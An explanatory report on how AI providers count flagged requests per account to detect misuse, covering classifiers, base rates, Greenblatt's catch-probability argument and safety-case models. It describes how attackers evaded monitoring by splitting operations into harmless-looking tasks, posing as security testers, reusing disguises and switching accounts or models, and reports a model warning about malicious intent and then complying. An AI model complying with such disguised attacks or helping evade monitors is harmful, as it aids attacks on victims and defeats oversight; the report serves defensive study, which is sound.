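# Volume Thresholds for Monitoring Access to Dangerous AI Capabilities

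## How counting use can reveal misuse

Companies that offer AI models to the public can measure how much each customer uses a model for risky kinds of work, such as hacking or dangerous biology. They can then look more closely at any customer whose use over some period passes a set level, called a volume threshold. This method relies on the idea that a pattern of use can be informative even when no single use is.

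Someone who asks a model one question about a weakness in a common piece of software could be a student, a journalist, a programmer who has to fix it or a thief, and it is almost impossible to tell which from the question alone. But students and journalists seldom need to send several thousand such requests in a week. Most of the people who do are probably professional security testers or attackers, so when one account sends that many, the company has a reason to find out which kind of user it is serving.

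In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its Claude models against roughly thirty organisations, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had built software that split the operation into small technical tasks, such as scanning a system for vulnerabilities or checking whether a stolen password worked. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers also told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. At its peak the campaign produced thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually led to its detection, but does not report that any fixed number of requests triggered it. The monitoring did not protect every target, as investigators confirmed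 a handful of successful intrusions.

### One request or a whole account

Anthropic acted here as a provider, a company that gives others access to a model through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send work to the model automatically. A request is one message or task together with the model's response. An account is the identity under which the provider accepts and bills for requests, and it may represent one person or a firm with thousands of staff. The provider wants to guard the model's dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could materially help someone cause large-scale harm, for instance by building a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems.

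The most direct safeguard is a classifier, an automated system that scores each request or response for risk so that the provider can block those that score too high. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, describes several options. Probes, small programs that read the model's internal activity while it works, cost the least to run. Separate language models trained to output a probability of harm are slower and cost more, but can draw finer distinctions. Human reviewers are slower still. A provider can also combine these tools, using a small model to screen everything and a larger one to check only the uncertain cases.

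A single request sometimes doesn't contain the information needed to identify misuse, however good the classifier is. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, published by Anthropic in February 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site's design or running a click farm, which fakes clicks to defraud advertisers, and the request would be the same in both cases.

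So the provider has to look beyond the request. According to Shah and colleagues, it could draw on earlier parts of the conversation, the same user's past conversations, other users' conversations, and background information about the user. Some of the data already exists because providers meter use to bill for it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in operation, finds that all four vendors it covers log the amount of text going in and out with every request.

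The obvious way to use an account's history is to add up its flagged requests, meaning those that a classifier has marked as risky. Sumers and colleagues point out a gap in this. If no single click looks harmful, ten thousand clicks add up to nothing. Their own method has a language model condense each interaction into a short summary, and then condense hundreds of those summaries, usually all from one user, into a report on what the account is doing overall. Human reviewers read the report, check the interactions that it cites along with a random sample, and only then decide whether to act. When Anthropic applied this to Claude's ability to operate a computer, the worst behaviour it found outside of known testers was a limited amount of advertising spam. (That was some months before the espionage case.)

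Mistakes do more harm when a provider judges accounts rather than requests, because a wrong suspension can stop all of a person's work, while a wrongly blocked request only denies them one answer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, appears to have recognised this problem. In *Cyber Safety*, a guide to the safeguards on its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, the company conceded that its access programme for security professionals might not suit everyone, and announced a plan to move away from account-level safety checks. However, its API guide for newer models still includes a form of them.

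### From a count to a decision

Suppose a provider investigates any account that makes more than 1,000 flagged requests about attacking software within seven days (an invented figure). An automated system continuously counts these requests for every account, at little cost, and flags an account when its count reaches 1,001.

At this point the provider knows very little, so it opens an inquiry. A member of staff reviews the account's activity, or the provider asks the user for identity, purpose or authorisation. A penetration tester, whom organisations pay to attack their systems and find weaknesses before criminals do, may be able to produce a contract that names the systems. If the answer is convincing, the provider clears the account. If it is not, or if the user does not answer, the provider can restrict or close the account. Where the law or its own policy requires it, the provider then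 makes a referral, reporting the user to the police or another authority. Anthropic took these later steps in the espionage case. Over ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.

The questions in an inquiry may amount to a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a banking practice in which a firm verifies who a customer is and, often, what the customer intends to do. BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses, gives the example of two customers who send similar requests. A genuine security firm looking for a bank's vulnerabilities in order to fix them should perhaps get the model's help, but an unknown entity based in North Korea should not. These checks take money and time, and they shut some people out. They also tie a verified name to conversations that may be very personal, since some people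 use AI models much as they would a therapist.

It seems better to check users when they exceed a threshold than before they get any access, because counting use imposes little on everyone and only the few accounts over the threshold have to explain themselves. Shah and colleagues make a similar point about access in general. They argue that a provider can offer a capable model to more people if it requires permission only when a user tries to use a capability with both harmful and legitimate uses.

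The threshold also doesn't have to be the same for everybody. Borrowing from finance, the Google DeepMind paper suggests watching for use beyond the volume expected of a particular user and for abrupt changes in an account's activity. A security firm contracted to test forty systems can reach a volume of use that would be very odd for a secondary school. The paper also mentions the best-known fixed threshold in finance, the American rule that banks report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and the customers who split their transactions to stay under it.

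### Three thresholds with similar names

"Threshold" has three meanings in this field, and it is easy to run them together.

The classifier's cut-off is the score at which the system marks an individual request as risky. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) test monitors that give a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and they treat the cut-off as a setting that a provider can adjust according to how many false alarms its human reviewers have time for.

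The volume threshold is a set amount of use by an account over a period, such as a number of flagged requests per week. Crossing it leads to an inquiry.

A capability threshold applies to the model, not to any user's behaviour. Shah and colleagues define it as a level of capability at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. Developers test for it with sets of tasks that stand in for the real harm. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards, which may include account monitoring.

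All three appear in *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI's guide for API customers. OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Cyber "High" and GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy in which it sets its capability thresholds, and these ratings bring additional automated safeguards. A cut-off applies to customers under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider does not store requests and responses after processing them. If a classifier flags a single request from one of these customers as suspicious, OpenAI may return an error. OpenAI may also suspend any API customer's access if suspicious activity in their traffic exceeds "defined thresholds". This is at least close to a volume threshold, although OpenAI gives no figure and does not explain whether some suspicious requests count more than others.

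The settings also affect one another. If a provider lowers its classifier's cut-off from 7 to 6, every account's tally of flagged requests stays the same or rises, so a volume threshold of 1,000 can catch people it did not catch before, even though nobody has changed their behaviour. A published volume threshold would therefore mean little without a description of the classifier behind it. A more capable new model might also justify a lower volume threshold than its predecessor, if fewer of its answers are enough to do damage.

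### Why a flag is not proof

A false positive is a legitimate request or account that the monitoring flags. Security work can easily trigger false positives because defenders and attackers do many of the same things. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, one user claimed that OpenAI had banned their account after they used its programming assistant, Codex, to examine Samsung televisions. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, responded that people should not lose accounts just for reverse-engineering a device (taking it apart to learn how it works), and described the blocks as largely accidental. In its API guide, OpenAI warns that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work, and offers a way to appeal.

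Shah and colleagues note that a provider trying to catch a larger share of misuse attempts will tend to burden legitimate users more, whether by flagging too many harmless requests or by slowing the model down, and that detection can also be very expensive to run. They do not offer a formula for the right balance, but they suggest matching the response to the strength of the evidence, at least to some extent. For example, instead of ending a conversation, a provider might insert an instruction that nudges the model towards refusing, which may harm the user's experience less if the alarm is false. An inquiry applies the same approach to a whole account.

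How bad the trade-off is depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all accounts that really are engaged in misuse. An invented example makes this plain. Say that a provider has a million accounts and that 100 of them belong to people planning attacks, a base rate of 0.01%. Its volume threshold catches 90 of the 100, which is very good, and flags only 1% of the legitimate accounts, which sounds good too. But 1% of 999,900 is about 10,000. The provider has some 10,090 flagged accounts, and fewer than one in a hundred belongs to an attacker. In general, if b is the base rate, c the share of misusing accounts that the threshold catches and f the share of legitimate accounts that it flags by mistake, then the share of flagged accounts engaged in misuse is

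bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

A threshold that flagged a hundred times fewer legitimate accounts, or one in ten thousand, and still caught 90 attackers would flag about 190 accounts in total. About 100 of these, slightly more than half, would belong to innocent users.

A flag raises the chance that an account belongs to an attacker from one in 10,000 to about one in 110 with the cruder threshold, and to nearly one in two with the finer one. That is ample reason to ask the user a question, but not enough on its own to justify a ban. A reviewer who can settle twenty cases a day would need about 500 working days to clear the accounts flagged by the cruder threshold, and under ten for those flagged by the finer one. Pramod and colleagues also stress that misuse is rare outside test sets, so they judge monitors by the share of harmful cases they catch while the rate of false alarms stays below a fixed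 ceiling.

A high count is also an uncertain guide to how dangerous a malicious user is. Anthropic's *Attack Navigator*, an analysis of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, reports patterns that challenge the usual assumption that attackers with more technical sophistication or a broader range of techniques pose a greater threat. A request count is a cruder measure than either, so it is unlikely to do much better.

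### Use that no provider sees

A provider can count only what passes through its own systems. Anthropic acknowledges in its espionage report that it can see only how Claude is used. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring, and that a provider's data therefore likely understates what the most capable attackers are doing.

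Someone who moves to another provider is still subject to that provider's monitoring, if it has any. Open-weight models are a harder limit on counting use, because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download. A person who runs one on their own hardware has no account with a provider, and nobody can count the requests. Refusals trained into the model are not much of an obstacle either, since Shah and colleagues cite evidence that users can easily strip these safeguards with some further training.

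Running an open-weight model locally is already an ordinary option for legitimate researchers. Matt Brown, a security consultant quoted by IBTimes UK, saw the commercial models' restrictions as a reason to invest in his own hardware and alternative models. He used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor attached to his propane tank. Running a model locally still takes suitable equipment and some skill, which will deter some of the people a provider wants to catch. For the rest, volume thresholds matter to the extent that the monitored models can do dangerous things that downloadable ones cannot.

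## How many requests serious harm requires

The case for volume thresholds assumes that causing serious harm with a model's help takes many requests. If a single answer were enough to build a weapon, the user would have that answer before any threshold could flag the account.

### Many chances to catch one person

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has turned this assumption into an argument for monitoring. Writing with GPT-4 and Claude 2 in mind, he took it for granted that skilled users could jailbreak such models, meaning that they could get them to answer requests they should refuse. He argued that a provider could still prevent catastrophes, because someone who needs hundreds of answers would have to get past the monitoring every time to avoid being caught.

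He had in mind a small group without top expertise who want to make a biological weapon and keep getting stuck. They would need something like many hours of expert advice, which he guessed would take at least hundreds of requests and possibly thousands. In his proposal, the provider offers its biology-capable model as a separate service and runs a know-your-customer (KYC) check on everyone who wants access, which makes it hard to get a second account. Several classifiers score the requests, and human experts read the most suspicious ones. If they find evidence of an attempted attack, the provider permanently bans the user and refers the case to the FBI.

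Let p be the probability that this system catches any one harmful request, and suppose that each request is an independent trial. The chance that a misuser gets n requests through in a row is then (1 − p)^n, and the chance that the provider catches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

In Greenblatt's example, the provider can afford human review of only the most suspicious 0.1% of requests, and the system catches just 5% of a competent misuser's harmful requests. If making the weapon takes 100 requests, the chance that all of them get through is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. In the other 99.4% of cases, the provider catches the misuser, on average at around the twentieth request.

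Fairly weak classifiers would be enough. On a service that handles a million requests a day, reviewers would read 1,000, and the classifiers would need to make a harmful request about 50 times as likely as an average one to be selected for review.

The same arithmetic works against legitimate users, though. A scientist whose requests each have a 0.1% chance of going to review has a 63% chance of at least one review over 1,000 requests. Greenblatt deals with this by leaving the decision to a human expert. A volume threshold deals with it by waiting for more than one flag. If the provider opened an inquiry only at the third flagged request out of 100, it would catch about 88% of misusers instead of 99.4%, but the share of legitimate users it bothered would fall from about 9.5% to about 0.015%. (Real virologists would do worse than that, because their flags come in clusters. If one of their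 requests looks suspicious, the next probably will too.)

A 99.4% catch rate may also be too low if enough people try. With 200 independent attempts, the chance that at least one person makes all 100 requests without being caught is about 70%. Greenblatt suggests that the provider should respond to what it finds, for instance by shutting the service down or making the monitoring substantially more reliable if more than three FBI investigations into attempted bioweapons are open at once.

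### When misses go together

The calculation's weakest assumption is that each request gives the monitor an independent chance to detect misuse. A person who has found a disguise that fools the monitor will use it again, and the provider then learns no more from a hundred requests than from one.

Suppose that the monitor never detects 20% of misusers and has a 6.25% chance of catching each request from the rest. The average catch rate per request is still 5%, since 0.8 × 6.25% = 5%. But the provider would catch only about 80% of misusers within 100 requests, and no more than 80% within a million. About one in five would escape after 100 requests, compared with about one in 170 if every misuser faced the same 5% catch rate.

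More generally, any variation in p between misusers lowers the share that the provider catches below what the average p would suggest, because (1 − p)^n is a convex function of p when n is larger than one. A test that reports only an average catch rate per request can therefore make monitoring look much better than it is.

| Harmful requests needed | Misusers caught at 5% per request | Misusers caught if a fifth are undetectable | Catch rate per request needed to catch 99% |
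|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 99% |
| 5 | 23% | 22% | 60% |
| 30 | 79% | 68% | 14% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 80% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 80% | 0.5% |

(The second and fourth columns assume independent trials and the same catch rate for everyone.)

Greenblatt's proposal includes two partial remedies. One is to build the monitor from several different models, some of which see only the request or only the response, in the hope that no single trick works on all of them. The other is a test by a red team, a group the provider recruits to attack its safeguards. The safeguards pass if the red team cannot get a moderate number of varied harmful requests, say 50, through without a very high probability of being caught. The test scores whole campaigns, so it would expose a trick that works every time, as long as the red team finds it before a misuser does.

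There is some evidence that monitoring misses whole groups of users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases the company disrupted, describes two researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins or build a catalogue of venom molecules. The work had stated medical purposes but could also have produced harmful agents. The company's biological classifier largely did not impede it, by design, because the classifier is meant to keep known weapons of catastrophic potential out of the hands of novices. For work outside that target, p is close to zero, and more requests barely improve the chance of detection. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from regions it does not serve.

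### The delay before someone looks

The formula also assumes that flagging a request stops the misuser immediately. In practice, a flagged request waits for a reviewer, and the user can keep sending requests in the meantime. If a misuser sends m more requests during the wait, the provider has to flag at least one of the first n − m requests to stop them in time, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^(n − m).

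Someone who needs 100 answers and sends 20 requests a day finishes in five days. With p at 5%, a two-day review delay lowers the provider's chance of stopping them from 99.4% to about 95%. A four-day delay lowers it to 64%, and at five days the review comes too late. The longest delay a provider can allow therefore depends on the misuser's pace as well as the number of requests. A large review backlog would lower the chance of stopping a misuser, just as an unreliable classifier would.

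Automated attacks leave no time for human review. At the peak pace of the espionage campaign described earlier, 100 requests take less than a minute. Greenblatt suggests the provider could pause a user once many of their requests have gone to human review. This is effectively a volume threshold, and it seems to be the part of his proposal that matters most against automated misuse.

### Biological weapons and cybercrime

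Greenblatt treats cybercrime differently from biological weapons. Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for a living, so unless models become far better than humans at it, they add to the harm mainly by making hackers' labour cheaper. One more successful hacker is bad but tolerable, unlike one more biological weapon. He estimates that a provider that wants to keep cybercrime damage below $100 million might only need to keep cybercrime requests from exceeding 100,000, whereas a few hundred requests could be unacceptable in biology.

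One group needs a few hundred requests for one weapon, so the provider has to watch each user closely. The 100,000 figure is instead a limit on misuse across the whole service. A provider could estimate total misuse from its monitoring without identifying every offender, and introduce stricter measures, such as KYC checks for all users, if the likely damage came too close to the limit.

The ceiling implies an average of $1,000 in damage per request, and a recent case suggests that this may be too low. According to the Israeli security company Gambit Security, a hacker used Claude to break into several Mexican government bodies. TechRadar reports Gambit's count of more than 1,000 requests from the attacker, which led to more than 5,300 commands over 34 sessions on the victims' systems. At Greenblatt's average, 1,000 requests would cause roughly $1 million in damage. But SC Media reports that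 the stolen data allegedly included nearly 195 million taxpayer records, and a theft of that size could plausibly cost more. However, Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach.

If Gambit's account is right, the case also shows that many chances to detect misuse help little when nobody acts on them. A monitor that had only a 0.5% chance of catching each request, independently of the others, would have a 99% chance of catching at least one of 1,000. According to research that the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent and then complied. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved. The attacker had also sent stolen server data through OpenAI's API, so neither company's request count covered the whole operation.

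An attack can involve far fewer human decisions than requests. Anthropic estimates that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign within the espionage operation. Attackers who delegate this much work to AI still generate many requests if each step goes to the provider separately, but the count becomes less informative once a single request can start hours of work.

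### How much help people have needed in biology

For biology, the best experimental evidence is about novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Laboratories use this virus to carry genes into cells. About half of the participants could use only the internet, and the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

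Participants with models averaged 23 requests a day, or nearly 900 each over 39 sessions. Only 5.2% of them completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had the internet alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is consistent with Greenblatt's guess that a novice would need hundreds or thousands of answers, since several hundred were not enough for most participants. But the trial does not show how many would have been enough, or whether any number would.

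It also gives a reason to doubt that volume tracks progress. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to analyze this way. Someone who sends many requests may be advancing quickly or may be stuck.

The trial was too small to rule out a real benefit. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues found that model users got further through the procedures. When they pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and the result may not hold for later models.

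The pace is perhaps the most useful number for designing a threshold. A participant who sends 23 requests a day, five days a week, sends about 115 a week. Even if a classifier flagged every request, someone working at this pace would never reach the invented threshold used earlier to illustrate monitoring, 1,000 flagged requests in seven days. A threshold suited to hackers' software could fail to detect a patient novice in a laboratory.

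Much of the difficulty for novices may lie in the physical work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models often raised novices to expert level or beyond on tasks that need only a computer, and that the models' safeguards did not meaningfully impede the novices. A person with laboratory skills might therefore need far fewer answers than the novices in the wet-lab trial.

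Anthropic's cases suggest the same thing, although the company does not claim that any of the scientists involved meant harm. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on stronger models, so all of it took place on the company's weakest ones, and Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical. In another case, a customer of a covert reseller used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The draft included the central hypothesis, experimental design, dosing and statistics. The two projects are hardly comparable, and a grant application is a long way from a weapon, but a provider has far fewer requests to count when a strong model works for an expert for an hour than when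 a weak one is used for weeks.

### When a handful of requests is enough

One early response to Greenblatt agreed that his argument held for the models of the time but objected that it would not hold for later ones. AI systems already outperform human experts at some narrow tasks, such as predicting how proteins fold, and future ones might be better than experts at finding toxic substances. A few requests that slipped through could then be dangerous, so the provider would have fewer chances to catch an attacker. The response added that such a model would attract governments and other well-resourced attackers, who have little reason to attack a model that is only as good as the experts they can hire.

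The arithmetic supports the objection. If each misuser makes five harmful requests and the provider has a 5% chance of catching each one, it catches only 23% of misusers. To catch 99% of them, it would need a 60% chance of catching each request, which requires the reliable monitor that Greenblatt hoped to do without.

Greenblatt agreed that this seemed right. He had already said that one to thirty really good answers might be dangerous, for example by supplying a strong high-level idea or pointing to the ideal source online. He thought this kind of help would probably not add much, but acknowledged that the disagreement might depend on it. He added that models able to help so much in so few requests might arrive only after AI had transformed the world, when humans might no longer be the ones handling the problem. He worried about one exception, a specialised tool that designs drugs, viruses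 or proteins and carries out most of the process from start to finish. Such a tool might have so few legitimate uses that a person could check every request.

The first part of that reply now seems weaker. Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models. This uncertainty does not show that a handful of requests is enough today, but it does suggest that providers should not plan only for the novice who needs hundreds of answers.

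### Safeguards as added time

Greenblatt's formula assumes that an attempt ends when it is caught. Another approach is to estimate how much safeguards lengthen an attempt and how many people would give up. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) built a quantitative model on this idea in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some level, and theirs concerns a hypothetical provider. They consider novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

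The model starts with a time-cost curve, p(t), which gives the probability that an attempt succeeds if the person spends time t on it. Experts estimate one curve for a world without the AI model and another for a world in which people have it without safeguards. The second curve should rise sooner, because the AI model saves people time.

The next ingredient is willingness to pay, a distribution f(t) of how long people will keep trying. Most may give up after a few weeks, while a few persist for a year. If people make a attempts per year and each success causes damage D on average, the expected damage per year is

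R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The integral multiplies the chance of success at each length of effort by the share of people who put in that much effort, and adds up the results. The provider computes R twice, once without the model and once with the safeguarded model. The difference is the uplift, the extra damage the safeguarded model causes.

To find the time-cost curve for the safeguarded model, the provider has a red team try to get answers to a set of harmful requests. It records how long each member takes, which produces a safeguard evasion cost curve, E(r), the total time needed to get around the safeguards for r requests. If a misuser would make Q requests per day with an unguarded model, then

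p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

In words, a person who has had r answers has the same chance of success as before, but has spent E(r) longer getting there.

In an invented example, ten people a year start an attempt, and only those who finish the work can succeed, each with a 10% chance. With an unguarded model, they need 200 answers at five a day, which takes 40 days. Half of them last that long, which gives 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 successful attacks a year. Safeguards add 60 days, and only one person in ten lasts the full 100, so the figure falls to 0.1. Without any AI model, the work takes 150 days and one person in twenty lasts, which gives 0.05. The safeguarded model therefore adds 0.05 attacks a year, compared with 0.45 for the unguarded one.

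E(r) includes the effect of account bans. Banning red-team members during the test would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks, so the provider lets them continue, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their time. A different red team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get past the KYC checks, and experts adjust for illegal methods that the testers cannot use. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, which worked on the model, explains that testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so the provider tests the parts separately and combines the results.

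The value of a ban therefore depends on how quickly people come back. Suppose the 60 days in the example consist of 30 days spent on jailbreaks and three bans that each cause a ten-day delay. If getting a new account takes only three days, the safeguards add 39 days, and the misuser reaches a 10% chance of success on day 79 instead of day 100. Anthropic found that one operator, who ran a covert platform for life scientists, regained access within days of a ban. A lone novice would presumably find this harder than a commercial reseller with many customers, but the case shows that a ban may not end an attempt. A volume threshold that leads to a ban has the same limitation, particularly if a misuser can spread requests over several accounts.

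The model leaves out some things that Greenblatt counts on. It assumes that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, so it doesn't account separately for the fear of prison. It also assumes that people would benefit from only a fixed number of requests per day. The example safety case supposes that experts have put this number at no more than three for a novice. That is far below the 23 a day in the wet-lab trial, though many of those would not have counted as harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a provider can choose them so that the model errs toward overestimating risk.

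The model also covers slow reactions by the provider. In one simulation, a jailbreak that works on every request suddenly becomes available. The risk takes three months to cross the acceptable level, because novices still need time to finish their attempts. A provider that improved its safeguards or restricted access within a month would be quick enough, but a month would be far too long if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days.

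None of these numbers measures real misuse. The simulation runs on example parameters, and a provider using the method would have to survey experts for several of the most important inputs, including the number of attempts and people's persistence. Clymer and colleagues call the simulation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say this kind of safety case is difficult to justify for threats where a few requests can cause significant harm.

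## What providers count

The estimates so far treat all harmful requests alike. But a request can be a one-line question or an instruction that keeps a model working for hours, and its content can range from routine to criminal. A provider has to choose a unit to count, then decide how much weight to give each kind of use and how long to keep it on a user's record.

### Requests, tokens, actions and hours

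The simplest option is to count every request, whatever its content. This needs no classifier, and it can reveal attackers who split an operation into harmless-looking tasks. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company compares signs of abuse, such as unusual spikes in an account's activity, with typical patterns of use. But the accounts with the highest counts would presumably belong to businesses with many customers, and the count would miss attackers who work slowly.

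Flagged requests are a more direct sign of misuse. A provider can count them or calculate their share of all requests, which Sumers and colleagues call the violation rate. Suppose two accounts each have 50 flagged requests in a week, one out of 100 requests and the other out of 100,000. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, the second account should have about 100 flags from harmless use alone, so its 50 are unremarkable. The first account should have none. A count alone treats the two accounts alike. But the rate can miss a criminal inside a large company's account, who could send 50 seriously harmful requests and barely change it. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, gives business customers both figures for each of their own users.

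Tokens, the unit in which providers bill, measure the amount of text. A count of output tokens changes little when a user breaks one long task into fifty short ones. But a short answer can be more dangerous than a long one, and pasting in a manual uses many input tokens. Counting input and output separately helps. In the espionage case, the difference between input and output volume helped Anthropic confirm that Claude was analysing stolen data rather than writing explanations for people to read.

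All of these units work less well for agents, which are models connected to tools that let them run code, open web pages or send messages. The user gives an instruction and the model responds with a tool call, such as a command to scan a server. Software runs the command and returns the result, and the model chooses its next call, until it finishes the job or stops to ask a question. If the customer's software runs this loop, each round reaches the provider as a new request, but if the provider runs it, the user may send only one instruction in several hours.

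Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, an instruction set off around ten actions on average and sometimes over 100. Novices got about five actions and 600 words of output per instruction, while experts got 12 actions and 3,200 words. A threshold of 100 instructions would allow a novice about 500 actions and an expert about 1,200. The ratio of AI work to human work can be far higher in an attack. In one example from the espionage campaign, Anthropic describes one to four hours of work by Claude and two to ten minutes by the human operator.

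Counting tool calls corrects for much of this and also shows what the model did. Pramod and colleagues test a version of their monitor that evaluates the assistant's latest action instead of the requests it received. A refused request for ransomware is alarming but leads to no harmful action, while a bland instruction to an agent can end with a break-in. Counting both requests and actions seems worthwhile, since requests are better evidence of what the user wants and actions are better evidence of the damage.

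A single tool call is often hard to interpret by itself. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to rate nearly a million tool calls from the company's API for risk on a scale from 1 to 10. One group of calls, which hid backdoors for stealing access keys in ordinary-looking software, averaged 6.0. Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest groups were security tests, but it cannot confirm this from its side. It also has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session, so it could not follow how the actions combined. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that agents that operate a computer are substantially harder to monitor than chatbots.

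A provider could measure agents' use in hours of autonomous work and examine the very long stretches without bothering many people. Anthropic reports that the median stretch of work in Claude Code, from an instruction to the next stop, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. However, elapsed time can understate how much work was done, because a faster model does the same job in less time, and ten agents working side by side for an hour do ten hours' work. The provider also needs to know when a session starts and ends, which Anthropic can see in its own product but not in agents that customers build on its API.

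A provider could also count distinct targets, meaning the separate systems or organisations that a user's requests concern. A thousand scans of one server probably come from its owner, whereas a thousand scans spread over thirty unrelated organisations need an explanation. Targets also give the inquiry something to check, because a penetration tester's contract should name the same ones. But the provider has to extract them from the content of requests, and a practice copy of a bank's website may look just like the real one. A count of targets would also miss an attacker who concentrates on a single victim, and biology has no clear equivalent. (Computing power, another possible unit, matters mainly in rules on what providers must report to governments.)

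### What makes a request risky

Most of these counts depend on a judgement about which requests are risky. Anthropic has published unusually detailed categories for the classifiers that sort cybersecurity requests to its model Claude Fable 5 by how dangerous they are. "Dual use" here means useful for both attack and defence, and an exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to break into a system.

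| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, getting past a login, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
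| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from errors |

Authorisation matters most in the second category. Someone who tries stolen passwords on a bank's login page may be committing a crime or doing a job the bank pays them for, and the commands could be identical. Anthropic writes that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier has only the text, and users can claim anything in it, as the espionage group did when it claimed to work for security firms. Fable 5's classifiers are therefore meant to block this category for everyone until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

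A provider that has checked a user's authorisation could weigh the same request differently, but it would need to know what the authorisation covers. OpenAI ties approval under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to a particular person or service, project and model, so approval for one project would not cover similar work elsewhere.

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading security software and moving data out of a network, but it prohibits both because of the potential for harm. A prohibited request is therefore strong evidence of what the user is doing, but somewhat weaker evidence of whether the user is an attacker.

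Counting blocks directly also works poorly. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. If every block counted against the user, a programmer who does a lot of ordinary debugging could build up a bad record. Counting each request under its most likely category would be fairer. A count of blocks also leaves out the requests that matter most, the harmful ones that the classifier let through, so providers need to review traffic afterward as well. Anthropic lists such offline monitoring among Fable 5's other safeguards.

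The categories will also change over time. Finding a given vulnerability is high-risk while no other widely available model can do it and low-risk once many can, so a user's count of flagged requests could fall even if their behaviour stays the same. The cyber classifiers do not cover fraud without malware or the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, although separate classifiers cover some of what they leave out. An attacker who begins with a scam and ends with a break-in might therefore have two modest counts instead of one large one.

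### Turning counts into a score

Counting flagged requests gives a request for ransomware the same weight as a request for a port scan. Microsoft describes a more detailed method for Azure, in which classifiers first assign severity levels to harmful content. The system then scores a customer's pattern of use, taking into account the frequency and severity of harmful content, the trend and urgency of the pattern, and whether the behaviour seems intentional. Repeated attempts to jailbreak the model count as a sign of intent, which is reasonable because they are less likely to be accidental than triggering a filter once. Microsoft does not publish the weights it gives these factors.

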